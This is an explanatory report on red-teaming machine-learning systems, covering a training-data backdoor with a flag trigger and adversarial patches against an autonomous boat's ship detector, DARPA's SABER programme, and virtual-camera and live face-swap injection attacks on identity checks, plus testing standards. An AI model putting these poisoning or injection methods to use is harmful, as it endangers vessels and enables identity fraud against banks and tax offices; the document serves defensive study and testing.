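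The team found weaknesses before it attacked anything. The module relied on one type of sensor, did not clean or check incoming images, and had no defence against adversarial inputs. The station's software log did not list the module, so later updates might miss it. Several common development libraries had published vulnerabilities, but most of these needed only a software update, and most would not have affected the finished model.

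The most effective attack was a backdoor. The team wrote malware that altered the training, validation and test pictures, and delivered it with a USB device that imitates a keyboard. Windows 11's antivirus software did not react. The model trained on these pictures detected ships normally until a multicoloured flag came into view. The model then assigned the ship with the flag to a class that counted as no detection, and the boat ran into the ship. An accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor, because the malware had also altered the test pictures.

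The boat's decision rule determines which errors are dangerous. Bauza stops for any object it detects, so it would still stop if it mistook a tanker for a seabird. To keep it from stopping, an attacker has to prevent it from detecting the tanker at all.

The team tried patterns ranging from A4 size to two metres by one. Bright patterns worked at greater distances than marine camouflage, and the position of the sun made a large difference to the result. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the detector and the attack. The team gave no success rates for these conditions, so an analyst can't work out how often the flag would succeed on an average day at sea.

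Walter and colleagues considered an adversarial patch one of the most likely attacks, because the attacker only has to put it somewhere the boat will pass. They computed a patch without using the model's internals and digitally added it to a ship's wheelhouse in an image, and the detector no longer recognised the ship. But the image showed rain and waves, and the detector had been only 57% confident about the ship before they added the patch. MITRE's exercise is better evidence that a printed pattern can still work when a camera captures it, though it tested faces, not ships.

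The team also altered the pixels of a picture directly, which lowered the detector's confidence in a boat from 82% to below 30%, the threshold under which the software ignores an object. They thought this attack unlikely because the attacker would have to change up to 60 frames a second inside the vessel, and someone with that much access could take over the flight computer by simpler means. In Breier and Hou's terms, the simpler attack dominates the pixel attack. The team did not try to steal the model because it is easy to rebuild and contains nothing sensitive.

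Their main advice to developers was to combine several types of sensor. They also recommended storing training data securely, using cryptographic checksums to reveal tampering, and requiring more than a password to access the cloud account used for training. They further advised training the model on adversarial examples and showing its outputs only to the operator.

The team tried one defence, a network that searches a data set for poisoned pictures, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.71. In a set with 100 poisoned pictures and a similar mix to the test data, it would flag about 81 pictures, ten of them harmless, and miss 29 poisoned ones. The network is useful for choosing pictures to inspect by hand, but the 29 it misses may be enough to leave the backdoor in place.

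Walter and colleagues call the checklist highly effective, but they developed it during the same tests, and no other team examined the boat without it. The results show that the software had serious weaknesses, but they are much weaker evidence that a different checklist, or none, would have missed them. The team planned later attacks on vessels that combine cameras with radar, infrared and AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions.

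### SABER and tests in the field

Two years later, the US defence research agency DARPA was still dissatisfied with the evidence because researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they controlled the data and could inspect the model, according to its *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). DARPA responded with a programme to build a red team for military AI that could serve as an example. DARPA's *SABER* lists the targets as autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

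The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the defence magazine SIGNAL that testers had concentrated too much on the model and too little on its surroundings, sensors and data links. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years. The team prepares for four months, then runs exercises with ground vehicles for nine months. It then repeats the exercises with drones and finally turns the lessons into written procedures.

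DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the most detailed rules, in its answers to bidders' questions. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The red team works with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently for attackers who can't query the system. Comparing these levels would measure how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker knows less, which the analyst otherwise has to guess.

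The team must also deliver its attack to the target, for example by breaking into a sensor or placing a patch in the landscape. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras, so a pattern that fools only one sensor may not work. DARPA measures the effect on the vehicle and on the decisions of the person supervising it. It also measures the computing power the team uses, which is part of the attacker's costs that Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to report.

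### What the published accounts leave out

MITRE has not published which service its team attacked, how many attempts it made or how many succeeded. Its record also omits whether the vendor learned of the attack, changed anything, or let anyone try the pattern again. Other entries in MITRE's catalogue of attacks do include such facts. After a researcher reported an attack on MathGPT, a program that answers maths questions, the developers filtered certain prompts and replaced an exposed key. For an attack on Google's chatbot Bard, MITRE notes that Google fixed the weakness, but MITRE can only guess how. MITRE also keeps a catalogue of defences, but has not yet linked any of them to *Physical Countermeasures*, its entry for printed patterns and similar objects.

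Walter and colleagues left the reporting and re-testing parts of their checklist out of the paper, partly to avoid repetition, and kept the full report confidential. Their advice on extra sensors may well be right, but they published no test of a boat with those sensors.

The gap is partly deliberate in SABER's case. DARPA told bidders it wanted vulnerability assessments and was not interested in defence. The red team will pass its findings to the people whose vehicles it attacks, but making those vehicles more robust is outside the programme. The contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything, and no exercise results appear to be public so far. A trial of robotic vehicles in South Australia in late 2023 left a similar gap. Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*, quotes a US official who said the partners had used red-teaming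 "to assess and mitigate vulnerabilities", but reports no findings or fixes.

Owners have good reasons to keep a weakness secret until they fix it. Afterwards, they could confirm in one sentence that they changed the system and that the original attack and its variants then failed, which would give an attacker little help. Without that confirmation, outsiders can't tell whether the owner fixed the weakness or never acted on the report.

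The testers' independence also matters, because insiders may share the designers' assumptions, even though they know where to look for weaknesses. MITRE argues that an AI red team should sit outside any single agency or company. The University of Plymouth operates Bauza, and the dropout module appears to be the work of Barrett, one of the three testers. iProov (2025), whose red team supplied ATLAS with an attack on mobile identity checks, sells such checks.

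### From a finding to a design change

If the owner of a face-identification service receives a finding like MITRE's, the owner's engineers first reproduce it with several people and in different light. They also need to test without the pattern, since a service that confuses two people without it has a different fault.

They then name the assumption that the attack broke, and the wording affects what gets fixed. On Bauza, if they wrote that the detector wrongly assumed every flag was harmless, somebody would train it to ignore flags. They could instead write that the boat assumes the sea is empty when it detects nothing in the picture. That assumption covers the flag, the patch, the altered pixels and a camera housing caked with salt.

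The attacks are then rated on the same scale as in the threat model, using measurements instead of guesses. If one attack's rating changes, the ratings of similar attacks may change too.

After choosing a fix, the company assigns it to an owner, a named person with the authority and budget to make the change. The owner can't be a tester or a department. The red team should write the re-test before the engineers build the fix, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a test that the fix will pass. As with the copied number plate, the re-test needs both the original attack and variants aimed at the fix (adaptive attacks). The company records any attack that still works as residual risk, with the name of the person who accepts that risk and a date to review it.

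### Choosing between fixes

The table applies six kinds of fix to the two systems. Neither owner is known to have adopted them.

| Kind of fix | Face-identification service | Boat | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an exposed function | Stop showing customers which people the model can name | Stop sending confidence scores ashore | An attacker who learns the names elsewhere or uses a substitute model |
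| Authenticate the input | The camera signs its pictures | Checksums protect the training data | A pattern in front of the genuine camera |
| Add an independent sensor | A card reader | Radar | An attack on both, or on the rule that combines them |
| Harden the model | Train it on faces with patterns | Train it on ships with patches | Patterns of a new kind |
| Add human review | A guard compares the person with the stored photograph | An operator confirms that the way is clear | Tired or hurried reviewers, or none at all |
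| Restrict the conditions of use | Only at staffed entrances | No independent travel in ports | People who ignore the restriction |

Removing a function usually takes little work and is easy to check, because a tester can see whether the interface still returns the names. It slows the attacker but leaves the model's weakness in place. Authentication would not have stopped MITRE's pattern or the patch on the wheelhouse. Checksums could have exposed the poisoned training pictures if the malware could not also replace the checksums.

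A hardened model is harder to check because a run of failed attacks, like the carmaker's year without a recorded sticker attack, doesn't rule out successful ones. If 60 independent attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.9% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who can try twenty times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, points out that robustness against one type of attack may not extend to others.

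An independent sensor avoids much of this difficulty because a pattern printed to fool a camera would not be expected to fool a radar. The benefit depends on how the system combines the two. If the boat stops when either sensor reports an object, an attacker must defeat both, but false alarms become more frequent. If the boat relies on the camera alone when the radar fails, the attacker can jam the radar and then show the camera the patch. Walter and colleagues warn about relying on the one sensor left working in this way.

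Human review suits the face service better than the boat, because the boat's module takes control only when the operator has lost contact. MITRE describes a hypothetical intruder wearing a barely visible lapel sticker that makes a face-recognition system identify him as someone else. A guard at the door who looks only for suspicious objects could miss the sticker, but would have a fair chance of noticing the error by comparing the visitor with the matched employee's photograph.

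Restrictions on how a system may be used are much easier to write than to enforce. Anyscale maintains Ray, a program for running AI workloads, and refused to treat a missing login check as a flaw because customers were meant to run Ray only on safe networks. Some customers connected it to the internet anyway. According to MITRE, attackers had been exploiting exposed installations for at least seven months when researchers discovered the attacks. A restriction that the system itself enforces, such as one that stops a boat from entering a port without its link, is much more dependable than one that is only written in the manual.

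### A constructed finding record

The following record is invented, including the warehouse, the test and all the numbers. It uses the points scale from the car standard.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Side door of a medicines warehouse, which opens when a face-identification service recognises one of 40 employees |
| Scope and access | Two weeks; an ordinary employee's account; no access to the model |
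| Finding | The door opened for a tester in a cap with a printed pattern and logged her as the night manager |
| Reproduction | With the pattern, 14 of 20 attempts; with a plain cap, 0 of 20; a second tester with the pattern, 11 of 20 |
| Broken assumption | The service confuses people only by chance, so nobody can choose whom to be mistaken for |
| Rating | Time 1, expertise 6, knowledge 3, window 1, equipment 0: total 11, high feasibility; major impact; risk 4 |
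| Fix | The door reads a staff card and compares the face only with the card holder's picture; the service's test page stops showing names and scores |
| Alternative rejected | Retraining the model alone, because new patterns might still work |
| Owner | Head of site security, by 30 June |
| Re-test, written before the fix | The pattern without a card; the pattern with the night manager's card; a new pattern with another employee's card; the pattern with the card reader unplugged |
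| First result | No card, 0 of 20; manager's card, 13 of 20; new pattern, 9 of 20; reader unplugged, the door opened on the face alone |
| Correction and second result | The door now stays locked if the reader fails; reader unplugged, 0 of 20 |
| Residual risk | A stolen card with a pattern for its holder. Window rises to 4: total 14, medium feasibility; risk 3 |
| Accepted by | Operations director, for 12 months, provided that security cancels lost cards within an hour |
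| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, or somebody steals a card |

The most useful finding in the re-test concerns the unplugged reader. An engineer had presumably wanted to avoid locking staff out when the reader broke, but this made the original attack possible again for anyone who could pull out a cable.

The record also shows that the door's security depends mainly on the cards. The pattern still works about as well as before for an attacker who has the right card, so the face check adds little against someone who has prepared for it. The director has accepted this limitation. If a manager later proposes abolishing the cards to shorten the morning queue, the reason for keeping them is on record.

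## Fake camera video in tax and bank identity checks

Unlike the medicines warehouse in the invented record, which owned the camera at its side door, a bank or tax office that checks faces over the internet has to rely on the applicant's own phone, which the applicant may have altered. Banks call the procedure "know your customer", or KYC. The applicant usually photographs an identity document and then records a short video of their face. The service compares that face with the document or with an official database, and a liveness check should catch anyone who merely holds up a photograph.

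### The Shanghai invoice fraud

Starting in 2018, two people in China posed as others to pass a Shanghai tax office's face check. They created a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. According to MITRE, they collected $77 million.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, which relays a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, gives the suspects' surnames as Wu and Zhou. Prosecutors said the group had bought personal data and high-definition photographs on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, shook, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said they had used a special phone. The phones were cheap models with an altered version of Android. During the check, the phone's camera did not start, and the system received the prepared video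 instead. Software that does this is called a virtual camera. Other programs treat it as a camera, but its pictures come from a file or another computer.

The accounts agree on this method but describe the money differently. The South China Morning Post put the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, which drew on that article, says the pair netted the whole sum. A MITRE leaflet (2023) refers to "losses of over $77 million". All these figures probably come from the same 500 million yuan, which is $77 million at about 6.5 yuan to the dollar.

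MITRE's figure is the face value of the invoices, so it is a safer measure of the volume of false invoices that went through the system than of what anybody earned. If the clients paid 2% of face value, for example, the pair took in 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. The state's loss is a separate amount that depends on how much tax the clients avoided.

The sources differ less on the dates. *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a two-year fraud that came to light in 2020, while Biometric Update reports that it lasted less than two years.

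There may also have been more people involved than MITRE's account suggests. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported on a briefing by prosecutors in Hongkou, the Shanghai district that handled the case. The briefing gave no names or amounts, but it seems to describe the same fraud. Investigators of a large invoice fraud found people who had made the videos and got the invoice sellers past the face check. These people had done the same for other clients on payment, security and government service apps. The authorities held them criminally liable for misusing personal information.

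An attacker who can hire a specialist needs little skill, which matters for the threat model. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) lists black-market prices of $5 for an identity document with a good photograph, $300 for software with video lessons, and $250 for a prepared phone. On the points scale from the car standard, a proficient buyer (3 points) who needs a week (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 8, low enough to fall well within the high-feasibility band. The attack on the car's camera cable also replaces the camera's pictures, but in an identity check the attacker owns the camera. The cable attack scored 43 before anyone had published a method.

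### What the liveness check assumed

The check tested whether the video looked like a living person, and the video showed a moving face. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," the suspect said. The designers had assumed that any video the system received came live from the phone's camera.

Better detection of animated photographs would not have made that assumption safe, because a fraudster could still have injected a real recording of the victim, perhaps from a video call.

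Prompts for movement do not justify the assumption either. Suppose an app asks for three different movements out of four, in random order. There are 24 possible sequences, so a fraudster with one fixed video would succeed once in 24 attempts on average. But a fraudster with a short clip of each of the four movements can play the clips in whatever order the app asks for.

If the reported dates are right, the weakness was public knowledge while the fraud was still going on. In *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (2019), Chen, Ma and Ma, researchers at the Chinese internet company Tencent, presented a way to inject video through hardware. Wang and colleagues also mention two young men who got past a local bank's face check in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts.

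*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) notes that earlier work had tested the robustness of face models but paid much less attention to the design of the procedure around them. Wang and colleagues studied 18 software kits that app makers use to add face checks to Android apps, and judged 11 of them insecure in design or implementation. With some kits, the phone held the list of required movements or the pass mark, so whoever controlled the phone could make the test easier. Others did not securely tie the liveness result to the picture it belonged to, so an attacker could substitute the victim's photograph after the liveness test without needing synthetic video.

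### iProov's live face swap

Prepared clips fail when an app prompts for a movement that none of them shows. Live face swapping removes that limit. The software uses pictures of the victim to replace the attacker's face in each frame of a live video, keeping the attacker's pose and expression. If the app prompts the user to turn left and smile, the attacker does so, and the victim's face in the video does the same. Random prompts are no harder for the software than predictable ones, because the attacker reads and follows them.

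iProov (2025) announced in December 2025 that MITRE had published such an attack in ATLAS. The head of iProov's red team, Panos Papadopoulos, had carried it out in an exercise that MITRE dates to 2024. The team collected identity details and face pictures from online sources and ran the face swap on a desktop computer. It streamed the result to an Android phone, where a virtual-camera app replaced the normal camera feed. A financial app's liveness check accepted the video, and Papadopoulos completed the identity check as someone else.

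Wu and Zhou's method in the tax fraud needed a specially prepared device, but iProov's virtual camera ran on a genuine phone whose owner had not removed Android's built-in restrictions. This difference is important because a bank that only looks for altered phones would have found nothing wrong with it.

iProov sells defences against this attack, so it gains if banks distrust the alternatives. It has not published the app's name, the number of attempts or the success rate, or said whether the app's maker fixed the weakness. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes a "test environment" and a simulated session, but neither term appears in iProov's announcement. It is therefore unclear whether the team faced all the fraud controls of an operating bank.

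iProov also claims more than the exercise can support. It argues that "active" liveness checks, which ask for movements, are particularly vulnerable. According to MITRE, however, the attack evaded both active checks and passive ones, which only analyse the picture, so it gives no reason to think active checks are the weaker kind. iProov calls MITRE's publication independent validation, but MITRE's record names iProov's team as the attacker and cites no other source. Being in the catalogue doesn't mean that somebody repeated the test.

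The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a broader review, suggests that most available tools are less capable. It covers 17 face-swapping tools discussed online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could feed a virtual camera. The reviewers took these details from the makers' descriptions without testing the tools. They also assessed eight camera-injection tools, which ranged from free to $3,000, and found that most had trouble staying in sync with prompts. Only three could handle live streams as well as recordings.

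These findings are compatible with iProov's success, since a fraudster needs only one combination of tools that works. But they suggest that an attacker who picks tools at random will often fail. The review covers a sample of publicly advertised tools from more than a year ago, and it predicts that face swaps will improve quickly.

### How common the attacks are

Criminal cases show that people use these methods to make money, but provide little evidence of how often. The Hongkou prosecutors took on 50 personal-information crime cases involving 104 suspects between 2019 and autumn 2021. They described defeating face checks as a new type of crime within that group, but gave no separate count for it.

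A more recent case was much smaller than the invoice fraud. *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), which the OECD's incident monitor labels as an AI-generated summary, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. We can't tell whether the platform's check was weak or stopped him nearly every time without knowing how many accounts he tried.

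The steepest growth figures come from companies that sell identity checks. The World Economic Forum cites a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, reported by iProov, and an 88% increase in 2025, reported by Jumio. An increase of 783% could mean a rise from 10 attacks to 88 or from 10,000 to 88,300. A vendor's count can also rise because the vendor gains customers or improves its detector. The count omits the most successful attacks, because a vendor can't count fakes it didn't detect.

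For its own threat model, a bank needs the number of attempts per 10,000 checks and the number of accepted applicants who later turned out to be impostors. The second figure takes months to collect, but it includes attacks that the detector missed.

### What the defences leave open

The table gives estimates of how well five design changes would work against the two attacks. The estimates are judgements based on how the attacks worked, not test results.

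| Design change | Prepared video on an altered phone | Live face swap on an unaltered phone |
|---|---|---|
| Detect virtual cameras and altered phones | Good, until fraudsters hide the traces | Good only if the app recognises the virtual camera |
| Hardware attestation | Good | Weak on its own |
| Unpredictable movements | Weak if the fraudster has a clip of each movement | Weak, apart from delays |
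| Unpredictable light | Good | Fairly good with the tools reviewed so far |
| Decide on the server | Protects the result, not the video | Protects the result, not the video |

The most direct response is to look for virtual cameras. An app can check for extra camera devices, known injection software and signs of an altered operating system, but these checks run on the attacker's phone. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the device, so the service can't trust anything the phone does or reports. The World Economic Forum found that virtual cameras installed at system level are particularly hard to detect, because they appear to every app as ordinary hardware. On desktop computers, a bank that rejects every virtual camera will also turn away some honest customers who use one for video calls.

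With hardware attestation, the evidence comes from a protected part of the phone that ordinary software can't rewrite. When the phone starts, this part records whether the operating system is the manufacturer's own. The bank's server sends the phone a random number, and the protected part signs the number and the record with a secret key that never leaves the phone. The server can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new each time, the attacker can't replay an answer from another phone.

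The altered Android phones in the tax fraud would presumably have failed this test. iProov's phone would presumably have passed, because attestation shows what software the phone started with, not where a video came from. The bank's app would still have to refuse video from every source except the built-in camera. Even then, an attacker could use a device that replaces the camera's signal in hardware without altering the operating system, and a fake USB camera can do something similar on a laptop.

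Attestation also creates a problem when customers have older phones or use a web browser. If the bank gives them an easier check, fraudsters will choose that route. The World Economic Forum's reviewers saw some injection tools get past checks in browsers, while the same kinds of tools generally failed against apps that tested their own integrity and gave users prompts.

Random changes in light are harder to fake than movement. The phone's screen flashes a random series of colours, and the server checks for their reflection on the face. With four colours and six flashes there are $4^6 = 4096$ possible sequences, so a prepared video would match by luck about once in 4,096 attempts. That figure does not apply to a live face swap, because the coloured light can fall on the attacker's real face and the software may carry some of it over to the victim's face.

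Timing makes the light test more useful. Suppose honest customers take between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds to respond to a prompt, and face swapping adds 0.2 seconds. An attacker who responds in 0.6 seconds then appears to take 0.8, which is within the normal range. A reflection involves no reaction time, so the same 0.2-second delay would be much easier to detect if the network connection is steady.

Only two of the 17 tools in the World Economic Forum's review had special features for matching or blending light, and these worked mainly on still or recorded material. Abrupt changes in light also made the edges of a swapped face more visible. This advantage may shrink as software gets better at rendering light. Bright sunlight can also hide the reflection from an honest customer's face, so the bank needs another procedure for honest customers who fail the check, and attackers can target that procedure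 too.

The server should choose the challenge and judge the response. A fraudster could then no longer change the pass mark, as they can with kits that let the phone set it. Wang and colleagues point out that the phone has to send a hundred or more frames instead of one to three, which is slow on a poor connection, and that a customer who gets one movement wrong may have to repeat them all. The server still sees only what the phone sends, so a convincing fake could still pass.

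A server, however, can compare sessions, which no single phone can do. This may reveal that one device has registered thirty people, or that the same wallpaper appears behind different faces. According to the World Economic Forum, organised fraudsters change devices and network addresses between applications to avoid such detection. That raises their costs, but at the prices Wang and colleagues found, a fraud on the scale of the invoice case could pay for many phones.

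Human review comes last in most of these procedures, and false alarms can far outnumber the attacks that reviewers see. Suppose a bank carries out a million checks a year, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its software flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the honest customers. Reviewers receive 900 attacks and 9,990 honest customers, or about 11 false alarms for every attack, while the other 100 attacks never reach them. If reviewers watch the same video the software examined, they may not do much better than the software, especially late in a shift.

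Evidence that did not come through the phone is more useful to reviewers. A bank can call an existing customer on a number it has held for years. It has no such number for a new customer, but it can delay large transfers until it has checked the person's documents another way.

The tax office could have limited the damage without improving the face check, by capping a new company's invoices at one million yuan a month until an inspector had visited it. Under that cap, one company would have needed 500 months to issue 500 million yuan of invoices. To finish within two years, the fraudsters would have needed at least 21 companies, all of which would have had to avoid an inspection.

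## Laboratory tests for injected video

The ratings in that table came from reasoning about two known attacks. A bank choosing between suppliers would rather have measurements made the same way for every product. Laboratories already make such measurements for presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection*, whose current edition dates from 2023.

### The test for masks and photographs

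A laboratory working to this standard tests the product on a set of fakes, such as masks and printed faces, and a group of genuine users, then reports two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the product accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it treats as attackers. If a product accepts 6 of 200 fakes and refuses 10 of 500 genuine users, its APCER is 3% and its BPCER is 2%. A buyer needs both rates, because a product that refuses everybody has an APCER of zero.

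An average detection rate over several kinds of fake can hide a serious weakness. ISO/IEC compares two imaginary products, each tested with ten kinds. The first catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second catches 85% of every kind. The first is the worse choice despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets in every time.

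A product can score perfectly on this test and still accept injected video. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) notes that ISO/IEC's framework describes nine points where somebody can attack a biometric system, and that the ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only one, the presentation to the camera. The tester holds a mask in front of a working camera, whereas in the Shanghai tax fraud the phone's camera never started.

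Good results in the test may encourage injection. Kévin Carta, a director at CLR Labs, says in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best liveness checks easily recognise a face shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

### Methods and instruments

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. It covers attacks in which somebody replaces the captured picture, or other biometric sample, before the software extracts features.

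CEN distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data gets into the system, from the injection instrument, which is the false data itself. In the tax fraud, the method was a phone with altered software and the instrument was a video made from a photograph. iProov's red team used a virtual-camera app as the method and a live face swap as the instrument. The distinction is useful because a fraudster can change one and keep the other, so two methods and ten instruments allow up to twenty combinations. If a bank learns to recognise one virtual camera, for example, the same face swap may get in through another.

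The CEN specification leaves presentation attacks to the older standard and doesn't count instruments that a system rejects only for poor quality. It also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that hold a device's keys. A laboratory may see that a phone with hardware attestation blocked an injection, but it needs another way to check the attestation itself. Some weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in face-check kits are probably out of scope too, because a fraudster who lowers the pass mark stored on the phone has not replaced any picture.

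The 2025 editions of CEN/TS 18099 are national editions of the 2024 specification, though suppliers and journalists often cite a 2025 edition as if CEN had revised the text. According to its cover, the Slovenian edition is identical to the 2024 specification. DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is the German version, and *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) from ÚNMS SR, the Slovak standards office, contains the English one. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), from Sweden, has the same scope and lists no changes, so it appears to be a national edition too. A buyer can treat certificates that cite 2024 and 2025 as referring to the same test.

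A real revision may come soon. CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years, and after two years it will ask its members whether to make it a full European standard.

### The international draft

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are using the European text as the starting point for their own standard, ISO/IEC 25456. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, committee member Andrew Hughes says that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while security specialists ask, "did I get in or not?" Hughes works for FaceTec, which sells face checks, so the committee includes people whose products will have to pass the test.

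The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), mostly follows the security specialists. A product fails if the laboratory finds an attack that works, repeats it at least once, and rates it at or below the difficulty that the product is supposed to withstand. The draft has three levels, which may differ in detail from CEN's:

| Level | Instruments | Methods | Working time | Attacks the product must withstand |
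|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | None | None | Developer's own declaration, or two to three days at a laboratory | Up to 19 points |
| 2, substantial | At least 10 kinds | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 points |
| 3, high | At least 15 kinds | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | Any score, unless the attack is impractical |

Before testing, the laboratory needs a "security target", a document that lists the product's assets, threats and defences and is effectively a threat model. The developer may write it, but the laboratory has to check it. At levels 2 and 3, the laboratory's tests must also include some methods and instruments that the document doesn't list.

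The laboratory also runs at least 300 transactions with genuine users. ISO/IEC recommends that the product refuse no more than 15% of them, which is generous. At that rate, a bank with a million honest applicants a year would turn away 150,000.

The laboratory first looks for a method that gets any false data into the system, and if it finds none in the time allowed, it doesn't have to make the instruments, such as deepfakes. A product could therefore pass because it blocked every virtual camera, without anyone testing whether it recognises a deepfake. If somebody later finds a new way in, the bank will be relying on a deepfake detector that the laboratory never tried. A separate ISO/IEC project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is meant to provide tests for such detectors.

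### Scoring an injection attack

The points resemble those in the car standard, but the laboratory scores each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. It then adds the two scores. The table applies the draft's values to two hypothetical attacks on an identity check that no employee watches. One attack uses a face swap and a virtual-camera app, and the other uses a purpose-built device that replaces the camera.

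| Factor | App: finding | App: repeating | Device: finding | Device: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 21 | 18 |

The app attack scores 16, so a product that accepts it fails at every level. The device scores 39, just low enough to fail a product at level 2. If a trained employee watches the video remotely, the score gains 2 points for finding the attack and 3 for repeating it, which brings it to 44. The same product then passes, with the device recorded as residual risk. That is reasonable if the employee would notice something wrong, but the points are added whether or not they would.

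Adding the two scores also makes an attack look harder than it is for most of the people who would use it. Someone who buys a finished device on the black market doesn't have to repeat the work of finding the attack, which accounts for 21 points. When rating car electronics, Breier and Hou scored the first attacker and later attackers separately, which better shows what happens once a tool is on sale.

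Scores can change after the test, as with the attack on the car's camera cable. David Yambay of the testing company iBeta expects them to fall as technology makes attacks easier. He sees this as an advantage because it keeps the standard up to date.

### Tests on sale and American requirements

iBeta began selling injection tests in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. The tests follow the European specification up to level 3. At level 2, iBeta uses virtual webcams and emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. At level 3, it also alters the Android operating system itself. Yambay recalls the limits as 39 points for level 2 and 49 for level 3. The ISO/IEC draft has no upper limit at level 3, so a pass at "high" may not mean the same thing under both documents.

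iBeta doesn't mind which part of a system stops an attack. This suits a bank that buys the whole system, because a fraudster has to defeat all of it. It is less helpful to a company that wants to build only the injection detector into its own app, since some other component may have done the work.

Testing is becoming harder for suppliers to avoid in Europe. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires documented evidence and tests of injection detection.

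The American rules are looser. They are part of SP 800-63-4, the US government's digital identity guidelines, whose volume on checking applicants is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). For presentation attacks, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* requires that a remote check wrongly accept fewer than 7% of attempts to impersonate someone with a fake, in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3.

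NIST sets no such limit for injection. A provider must take technical measures to increase confidence that the video comes from a genuine sensor, for example by detecting virtual cameras. It must also use authenticated, protected channels and analyse everything it receives for signs of forgery. It must test automated image analysis on available fakes and genuine media, and tell clients the rate of missed fakes if they ask. NIST recommends, but does not require, device attestation or sensor authentication, and independent red-team exercises to test the provider's fraud measures.

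A provider could therefore comply while missing 30% of the forged videos in its own test, as long as it documents the figure. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that SP 800-63-4 refers to CEN/TS 18099, but NIST's requirements on injection don't name the specification or any other standard test.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a laboratory makes $n$ independent attempts with one kind of attack and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success is the 95% upper bound:

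$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an organised group would open about ten accounts in 1,000 attempts. The laboratory would need about 30,000 failed attempts to lower the bound to one in 10,000, but 42 are enough to show a rate below NIST's 7% limit for presentation attacks.

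The attempts have to be independent. If a tester injects the same video 300 times into software that always gives the same answer for the same input, the 300 results provide no more evidence than one.

The attempts must also resemble what the attacker will do. If the laboratory divides its 300 attempts equally among ten instruments, it makes 30 with each, and the bound on the success rate of any one instrument is almost 10%. The 1% figure applies to somebody who picks an instrument at random, but a fraudster who learns which one works best will use only that one.

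ISO/IEC's *Detekce biometrického prezentačního útoku* (2024), the Czech edition of the standard for presentation attacks, notes that it doesn't take many presentations to establish that an attack reliably works. A laboratory can therefore fail a product after a few tests if the attack is reliable, but it is more likely to miss an unreliable one. If a face swap succeeds one time in ten and the laboratory tries it five times, it has a 59% chance of seeing no success.

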